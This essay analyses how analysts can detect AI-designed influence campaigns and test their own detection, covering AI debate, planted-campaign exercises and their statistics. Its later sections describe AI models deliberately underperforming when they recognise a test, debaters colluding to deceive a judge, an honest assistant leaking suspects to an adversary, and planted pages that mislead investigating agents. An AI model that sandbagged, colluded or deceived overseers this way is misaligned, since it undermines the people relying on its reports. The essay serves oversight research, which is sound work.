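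An appeal is one of the few times when the designer might have to answer questions. A platform could suspend a network and ask its owner to show that a random sample of the accounts belong to separate people. This would work against invented personas, but not against people the designer had paid or sincerely persuaded. The platform would also have to allow for real members who ignore the request or are afraid to identify themselves.

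Without checks of known strength, success depends on how well the judge understands the subject. Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%, though the difference could be due to chance.

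A harder exam gave a much worse result, although Sonnet was not trying to deceive. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, compared with 25% of the correct ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. An analyst's AI tool could do well on familiar campaigns but fail in the same way on one that is too sophisticated for it.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

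Debate has a weakness even when both sides are equally capable. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that the opponent knows the argument contains a mistake but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments.

For example, a model defending 300 suspicious accounts could supply a separate life story for each. If the accounts belong to a campaign, many of the stories are false. But each one may look plausible on its own, and the critic may not have time to investigate them all.

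In the solution that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, called prover-estimator debate, the critic doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

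They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with similar computing power. The current version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of a stable argument.

The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. An honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Suppose an attribution requires 20 independent steps to all be right. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is 82% likely, but if each is 96% likely, it is only 44% likely. Few analysts could tell whether a step was 99% or 96% likely. An attribution that rests on several separate lines of evidence would be more stable.

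The method rejects any claim that the prover can't establish, which its designers consider the safe choice. For campaigns, the safe choice depends on who has to prove what. If account holders must prove that they are genuine, the platform will remove honest people who can't, whereas if analysts must prove that there is a campaign, someone running a careful one will often escape. The theorem doesn't show who should bear the burden of proof.

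### Overseeing an AI system and hunting a campaign

Oversight researchers know which system they are examining and can make it take part. Analysts usually have neither advantage.

| | Overseeing an AI system | Hunting a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers questions? | The stronger system, under rules that the overseer sets | Usually nobody |
| What is under examination? | A known system or answer | Unknown accounts among millions |
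| How does anyone learn the truth? | In tests, the researchers already know it | Through a leak or a later investigation, if ever |
| What does a missed deception mean? | In nested oversight, one failed stage can undermine the rest | Another search may still succeed |
| What does a wrongful rejection cost? | A good answer | The speech or reputation of real people |

Debate is supposed to work partly because an AI system trained on the judge's verdicts learns to win by being honest. A hostile designer's rewards come from a client or from the campaign's success, so it lacks this incentive to be honest. Analysts can hold debates only among their own AI systems, which argue about the designer from the outside.

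This also removes one of debate's main benefits. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier experiments found the clearest gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and the gains shrank when the judge could read it too. The analysts' models would work from the same records as the analysts. The models could read far more of those records, which is useful, but they would have no other information about the designer's plan.

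There may not be a correct answer to check either. A network might include fake personas, paid supporters and sincere residents whom the personas recruited, and the answer to "Is this a campaign?" could differ for each group. Analysts can get more from AI tools by asking narrower questions, such as whether two accounts have the same owner or whether a named expert ever joined an institute.

Analysts can search for a campaign many times and need only one search to succeed. If each search has a 9% chance of finding the campaign and the searches are independent, ten searches have a 61% chance of finding it. In nested oversight, every stage must succeed, so the overall chance of success falls with each added stage. Real searches are only partly independent, since whatever hides a campaign from one model may well hide it from the next. Each additional search also produces more false positives.

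### Looking back with newer models

Analysts can also wait. The designer has to decide now what to post, but analysts can examine the records years later with better tools.

EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, interviewed an OpenAI investigator about an earlier case of this kind. Operators had begun to use faces from an early type of image generator, which analysts could not trace with an image search as they had traced stolen profile photographs. But the generator put the eyes in the same place in every picture. Once investigators noticed this, a colleague built a tool that used it to find such faces in large numbers.

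Old profile pictures from that generator still have the same flaw. To stay hidden, a designer therefore has to predict what later models will be able to detect, for as long as anyone keeps the records. Suppose a designer is 400 Elo points ahead of the analysts' tools at hiding campaigns, and those tools improve by 200 points a year. If the Elo formula applied, the analysts' chance of success on the same records would rise from 9% to 24% after one year and 50% after two.

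Waiting for a better model has limits, though. The election may be over by then, so a late discovery would mainly help with punishing the operator and recognising its next campaign. Platforms also delete data, and a better model can't recover missing login records. If the campaign's recorded behaviour exactly matches that of real users, no future model can use those records alone to tell the two apart.

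Pooling records helps with some of this. A model could compare a platform's login times with a registrar's payment dates and an AI company's logs across millions of accounts, which no human team could do. But someone would have to give it access to all three, and the pooled records would also be a powerful tool for monitoring dissidents.

### What language models have found so far

AI companies already use their own models in investigations. OpenAI says it builds tools to detect and expose covert influence operations, and that its investigators combine its technology with traditional methods. Neither statement includes a catch rate, so outsiders can't tell how many campaigns the tools found or missed.

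Published detectors often do well on accounts from state campaigns that have already been caught. *Beyond Content* (2026) cites a study that used the content of posts on Twitter and Reddit and reached F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.99, depending on the campaign and platform. Another system started from known Russian troll accounts on Reddit and looked for others that behaved similarly, with an F1 score of 0.978. Analysts facing a campaign from a new designer won't have a list of known accounts to start from.

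These scores don't show how much a language model would add, but *Beyond Content* cites work in which language models helped when researchers gave them accounts' metadata and network connections as text. Analysts could therefore use models to examine accounts' behaviour as well as their posts.

Language models can also compare the meaning of messages, which helps when a campaign never repeats its wording. Antonakaki and Ioannidis added AI-written campaigns to real messages from 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posts failed once the campaigns avoided those signs. A model that compared meaning across languages still found the loud campaigns, including ones that used translation. It missed the quiet ones, and its false positives affected some political perspectives more than others.

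AI agents can now carry out longer investigations by choosing search tools, collecting the results and deciding what to look up next. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews several such systems and concludes that the approach is technically feasible. Only one system had a measured fabrication rate, which was 4%. None had been tested against fake intelligence reports or a database deliberately corrupted by an opponent, and a capable campaign designer could be expected to try both.

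### When the analysts' AI is the weak point

Analysts who rely on AI are limited by how capable it is. A research group may only be able to afford a cheap public model, while a government-backed campaign designer uses a stronger private one. Even a leading AI company may have a weaker model than a designer that has stolen or secretly developed a better one.

Using several models helps less if they have the same blind spots. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of campaigns. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of campaigns. But if they have similar training data and a common blind spot that covers 15% of campaigns, all three will miss at least 15%. A campaign designer that uses one of these models can look for the blind spot before starting the campaign.

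The designer can also influence the analysts' AI directly, because that AI has to read what the designer writes. A post that seems ordinary to people may be worded to mislead a model, and planted articles can give an investigating agent a false history of an organisation. Human analysts also read planted material, but an agent that works through thousands of pages unsupervised may build a long chain of conclusions on one false page. It is safer if the agent cites the original record for each step and a person checks the steps the conclusion depends on.

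The analysts' AI could also be working against them. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. This is especially concerning if the designer is an AI system and the analysts' tools are copies of it. Nested oversight has the same difficulty because it must start with a model the overseers already have good reason to trust.

An assistant that answers honestly may still have a hidden aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a model can debate honestly and within the rules and still disclose information it shouldn't. In an investigation, an assistant could answer every question truthfully but include details in a shared report that let the designer work out which accounts the analysts suspect. Analysts can measure an assistant's ordinary mistakes by giving it old cases with known answers, but they would learn less if it recognised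 the cases as a test.

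## Testing the analysts with planted campaigns

Another drawback of old cases is that they include only campaigns somebody exposed. If a platform has exposed 40 campaigns, analysts cannot tell from its case files whether it missed four others or 400.

Solved cases also tend to involve careless operators. In mid-2023, researchers at Indiana University found "fox8", a network of more than a thousand bots promoting cryptocurrency scams on X. Some of the bots had posted ChatGPT's refusals word for word, including the phrase "as an AI language model". In an article republished by Stuff, one of the researchers calls the coders "a bit sloppy" and says the team believes fox8 was "only the tip of the iceberg". The researchers would have missed a network that filtered out its refusals, so studying only fox8 could lead analysts to overestimate how often AI-run networks reveal themselves in their posts.

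Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that lists of accounts removed by platforms are incomplete and biased towards what the platforms already detect. Detectors trained on these lists inherit the same gaps and bias.

Comparing two teams of analysts helps a little in estimating how many campaigns exist. Suppose team A finds 40 campaigns and team B finds 30, with 20 in common. Team B found half of team A's campaigns, so it probably finds about half of all campaigns, which suggests a total of about 60. But if both teams look for the same mistakes, they will both miss campaigns that avoid those mistakes, and the true total will be higher.

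In a planted campaign, a red team plays the adversary and keeps a list of the accounts it uses, so the organisers can count what the analysts miss. Suppose the analysts find 24 of 30 planted campaigns and, over the same period, find 40 real ones. If real campaigns are as easy to find as planted ones, the analysts catch 80% of them and have missed about 10. But if real campaigns are harder to find and the analysts catch only 40% of them, they have missed 60.

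### Finding 39 bots on Twitter

*The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test of this kind, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in February and March 2015. In a simulated version of Twitter, the organisers replayed records of an earlier contest in which teams had run bots on the site to counter anti-vaccine activists. Six research teams had four weeks to find the 39 pro-vaccination bots among 7,038 accounts, without knowing how many there were.

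Five teams found all 39 bots. The winner, a company called Sentimetrix, did so by day 16 with one wrong guess. The University of Southern California took six days longer but made no wrong guesses. The remaining team found 38 bots and wrongly flagged 56 other accounts.

Sentimetrix found its first four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand. It found another 25 by looking for accounts that resembled or were linked to those four, and the last ten with a classifier trained on the earlier finds. All three top teams concluded that machine learning alone wasn't enough, because they had too few examples to train on.

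The conditions favored the teams, who knew the topic, which side the bots were on and that there were bots to find. About one account in 180 was a target. The teams lost only a quarter of a point for a wrong guess, and they learned immediately from a server whether each guess was right. Real analysts may wait years to find out. Some of the clues are also out of date, such as sentences that resembled the output of Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s.

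### Buying fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, tests live platforms without warning them. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports on the centre's sixth test, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid ten commercial providers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the engagement. The report gives the same price, €252, for this engagement and for a separate test with advertisements, so the exact cost is unclear, but it was at most a few hundred euros.

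| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement gone after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the report gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024, but these accounts should have been among the easiest to find. The same bots also promoted cryptocurrency scams and videos praising China's armed forces, which gave the platforms many chances to notice them. A designer that built new accounts for a single campaign would give them fewer chances.

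Removal is also an imperfect measure of detection. A platform may recognise a bot and leave it up, or remove it for something it did for another customer. When the researchers sent TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, the company removed the fake engagement from those posts but left it on the others, so it could evidently act once it was told which posts to check.

The purchases also tested how well investigators can follow money. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit analysed ten of the cryptocurrency payments and could reliably trace only four. The other six had gone through payment services that pool their customers' funds.

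### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers designed an experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview to measure persuasion, but it also showed whether a community would notice AI-run accounts without being warned. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the design. The researchers' accounts replied to 1,061 posts, randomly assigned to three groups. In the first group, the language models saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from the author's history. In the third, a model trained on comments that had previously changed minds in the forum wrote the replies.

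For each reply, the software wrote 16 drafts, had a model pick the best in a knockout tournament and waited at least ten minutes before posting it. The researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The replies changed the original poster's mind 18% of the time with personal details, 17% without them and 9% when the model had learned the forum's style. Human comments did so 3% of the time. Matching the forum's style may therefore have made the replies less persuasive, though few enough replies used it that part of the difference could be chance.

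The users never raised the possibility of AI, but some could have suspected it and stopped replying. Reddit's spam filters may have done better. According to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a second-hand report, the filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), meaning that Reddit hid their posts without telling the account holders. But there is no sign that anyone recognized the accounts as parts of one campaign until the researchers told the forum's moderators.

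Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. The accounts had posed as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that disclosing the experiment would have made it unfeasible.

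The university at first defended publication, saying that the insights were important and the risks minimal, but the moderators said it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Gilbert's objection applies to any secret test on the public. An exercise that leaves people doubting whether others online are real does some of the same damage as a campaign. The NATO centre reduces this risk by avoiding political topics, and OpenAI tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the same Reddit forum. Both choices make the test less realistic. A platform could also ask users in advance to accept occasional unannounced tests.

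### An election with simulated voters

Running a campaign in a simulation avoids deceiving anyone. In 2025, 108 teams from 18 Australian universities competed in Capture the Narrative, a four-week contest to sway a presidential election in an invented country. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes the country's 4,000 AI-run citizens, who read posts, changed their opinions and voted. Each team supported one of two candidates and could run up to 40 bots. The bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the simulated platform.

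*Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) reports the organisers' claim that the teams swung the result by almost two percentage points. According to Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative*, the other candidate won when the organisers reran the election without the bots. But one rerun is weak evidence, because if each of the 4,000 votes were an independent coin toss, two elections would typically differ by about one percentage point by chance.

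The contest did not test detection, because no team had the job of finding the bots. Among the participants Vassar and colleagues surveyed, 27% reported difficulty telling rival teams' bots from the simulated citizens, and 32% gave a neutral answer. Vassar and colleagues count both groups when they say that 59% couldn't tell them apart. The survey asked only how well people thought they could tell the difference. The organisers hope to add a defensive phase to future contests.

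The contest is more useful as a lesson in how to reward a red team. Teams earned points for engagement, and seven participants said they gave up subtler plans and resorted to spam. One team used 39 bots to like each of a fortieth bot's posts within minutes, which got the posts onto the trending page but would be easy to see in a coordination network. A red team has little reason to practise hiding unless it loses points when analysts find it. Participants also reported feeling less guilty about spreading misinformation after the contest than before, which organisers should take seriously.

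### A copy of Telegram with known campaigns

TeleTwin, released in October 2026, is a more careful attempt to build a testbed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built it from 1.07 million messages on their 195 Telegram channels covering the Middle East conflict. It simulates 100 of these channels hour by hour. An open-weight language model plays each channel, guided by the channel's description and eight of its real posts. The software sets each channel's usual posting rate and hours from records for March to May 2025. It also replays the real messages of 20 official and state media channels to bring news into the simulation.

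The researchers tested the copy on June to August, months they had not used to build it. Its daily volume of posts about the conflict correlated at 0.86 with the real volume, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But when war broke out between Israel and Iran on 13 June, this volume rose to only 2.2 times its earlier level in the simulation, compared with 10.6 times in reality.

The researchers then planted campaigns in the real messages. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels that published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts promoting a fictional story. The 20 designs differed in wording, language, timing, size and use of links, and the researchers generated each one three times. They tried five detectors and scored them by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

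| What the detector compares | What it caught | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts (1.0) | Paraphrased posts (0.36–0.53) |
| Shared links | Campaigns with a common link (1.0) | Campaigns without one |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes of each other (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Similar wording | Most paraphrases that used distinctive names (0.86–0.93) | Campaigns with only five channels (0.63) |
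| Similar meaning | Every campaign with four campaign posts a day per channel (1.0) | Vague stories posted once a day (0.87–0.94, but see below) |

Even with an AUROC of 0.94, a campaign channel ranks as less suspicious than 6% of genuine channels on average. With 195 genuine channels, about 12 would rank above it, enough to fill an analyst's list of the ten most suspicious. In the experiment, such a list contained one campaign channel on average. For the hardest design, in which each channel retold the story in its own voice, the average was 0.3.

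Lowering the threshold enough to catch eight of the ten channels in that hardest campaign would also flag about 17% of genuine channels, or roughly 30. That would include 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and none of the Israeli ones. The detector for similar wording had a different bias. During the war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact percentages mean little, but an organiser who reported only the catch rate would have hidden these biases.

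The researchers also ran three campaigns inside the simulation, and every detector failed there. The detector for similar meaning scored at most 0.61, even on a kind of campaign it had detected perfectly among real messages. The simulated channels all used the same language model and reacted to the same news, so their posts were about 40 times more alike than real ones by the detector's measure. Capture the Narrative may have the same weakness, because language models also wrote its citizens' posts. Organisers should check that a simulated platform's ordinary users are as varied as real people before drawing conclusions about detection from it.

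Some simulated channels that followed the campaign began to repeat its story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as members. These channels resemble the residents who sincerely opposed the dam after the personas persuaded them. A planted test therefore needs a separate label for people the campaign has recruited, or it will count flags on them simply as errors.

### What a perfect score proves

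Analysts who miss 10% of campaigns like the planted ones still have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of finding all 30 in a test. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n campaigns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After a perfect score on 30 campaigns, the miss rate could therefore still be about 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the organisers would need about 300 campaigns with no misses.

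If the analysts miss three of the 30, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%.

These figures assume that the campaigns are independent. The 39 bots in DARPA's contest seem to have come from two teams, and bots from the same team were similar. If a method tends to find either all of a team's bots or none, the contest amounted to two trials. Two successes in two trials are compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%.

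The result also applies only to campaigns like the planted ones. Suppose the 30 campaigns represent 80% of real campaigns, and the other 20% use methods that the red team never tried. Even if the analysts caught all 30, the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.8 × 10% + 20%, or 28%. Planting more campaigns of the same kinds would reduce only the first term.

Organisers also need to measure false positives, which takes a much larger sample. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector in the earlier example could wrongly flag only about one genuine community in 11,000. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take about 33,000 communities known to be genuine, with no false flags among them. On a live platform, organisers can't be sure which communities are genuine, because an unexpected flag may be a real campaign that nobody knew about.

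### Red teams no cleverer than the analysts

A red team can plant only the tricks it thinks of. If its members are no more capable than the analysts, the analysts could have thought of the same tricks. A good score is then weak evidence of how well the analysts would do against a designer whose plans neither side could have anticipated. TeleTwin has this limit too, because researchers chose the tactics and the language model only wrote the text.

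Organisers can handicap the analysts by withholding hosting records, to imitate a designer that leaves no links between its sites, or by giving them an older AI model or less time. DARPA could have rerun its contest without telling the teams which guesses were right. Comparing the results would show how much detection depends on each advantage. Organisers should also falsify some records, because analysts know when a record is missing but may trust a forged one.

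The people running the test can give the red team inside knowledge, such as the analysts' detectors, thresholds and notes on old cases. The red team can then predict what the analysts will check without being clever. This is probably harder on the analysts than a real campaign, whose designer has to guess much of this information, so analysts who still do well have good reason to trust those methods. But inside knowledge doesn't make people better at keeping a thousand personas consistent, and a leaked briefing would help real campaigns.

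They can also let the strongest available AI model design the campaign, preferably a helpful-only version. AI companies already use such models in their influence tests, but those tests have no analysts searching for the campaign. If the analysts used AI tools from two years earlier, the designer would have an advantage over those tools. But no exercise can include a designer more capable than the best existing model.

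To forecast how analysts would do against future systems, organisers could repeat the exercise with several designers and several sets of analysts' tools, then plot the catch rate against the capability gap, much as Engels and colleagues did for their four games. They would have to measure the gap on separate tasks, such as predicting which clues an analyst will check, because inferring it from who won the exercise would make the graph circular.

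The hard part is predicting the catch rate at skill gaps larger than those tested. Suppose analysts catch 50% of campaigns when the two sides are equal, 36% when the designer is 100 Elo points ahead and 24% when it is 200 ahead. The Elo formula predicts 9% at 400 points. A straight line fits the same results almost as well but reaches zero before 400. The catch rate could also level off at 20%, if one campaign in five leaves a payment record that no planning can remove.

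Distinguishing between these possibilities takes many campaigns. With 30 at each point, a measured catch rate of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points. Reliably telling a 50% catch rate from a 60% one takes nearly 400 campaigns at each point. Only a simulation could supply so many, but TeleTwin's results show that a simulated background can badly distort detection. A reasonable compromise would be to run hundreds of simulated campaigns, plant a few dozen similar ones in real records and check that the catch rates agree.

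### Models that recognise a test

An AI model designing a planted campaign may not try as hard as it would in a real one. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts that cheema discusses, awareness of being tested affected a choice the model made. Those audits covered the model's general behaviour, so the share could be quite different in an influence exercise.

Other models recognise tests too. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an evaluation in which Meta's Muse Spark named the organisations testing it and deliberately underperformed to protect its deployment. The article also says that an earlier Mythos model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. Organisers therefore can't rule out the problem by reading what the model writes. Developers may also find this awareness hard to train away. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming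 a Problem*, a researcher reports that it rose during a short training run even though the team had first removed the examples that showed it.

According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may concentrate on passing it, or may agree more readily to harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. Readier agreement would help organisers of a planted exercise who want to see the model's full ability. But a model that believed the test was about its safety might design a campaign that is easy to catch.

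Suppose a designer holds back in 43% of exercises, and analysts catch every campaign in those exercises and half of the campaigns in the rest. The measured catch rate would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.5, or about 72%, even though analysts catch only 50% of campaigns when the designer is trying.

The analysts' own AI tools may recognise the exercise too. Planted campaigns often have giveaways, such as TeleTwin's made-up organisations and its links to web addresses reserved for examples. A model could flag a campaign because it looks like a test and then miss a real one that works in the same way. Similarly, analysts who know an exercise is under way will probably search harder than usual. The NATO centre avoids this by not announcing its purchases.

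*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also offers a partial remedy. It identifies patterns inside open-weight models that accompany awareness of being tested, and uses them to make the models more or less aware. Organisers could run the same exercise with the model's awareness raised and then lowered, and a large difference in how often analysts catch the campaigns would reveal the distortion. They would need access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models.

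Even then, a designer more capable than the organisers might recognise any test they could build, and an AI system planning its own campaign would have a reason to let the analysts catch the planted ones. Low catch rates are therefore easier to trust than high ones. If analysts often miss campaigns from a designer that may be holding back, they would probably miss more from one that isn't.
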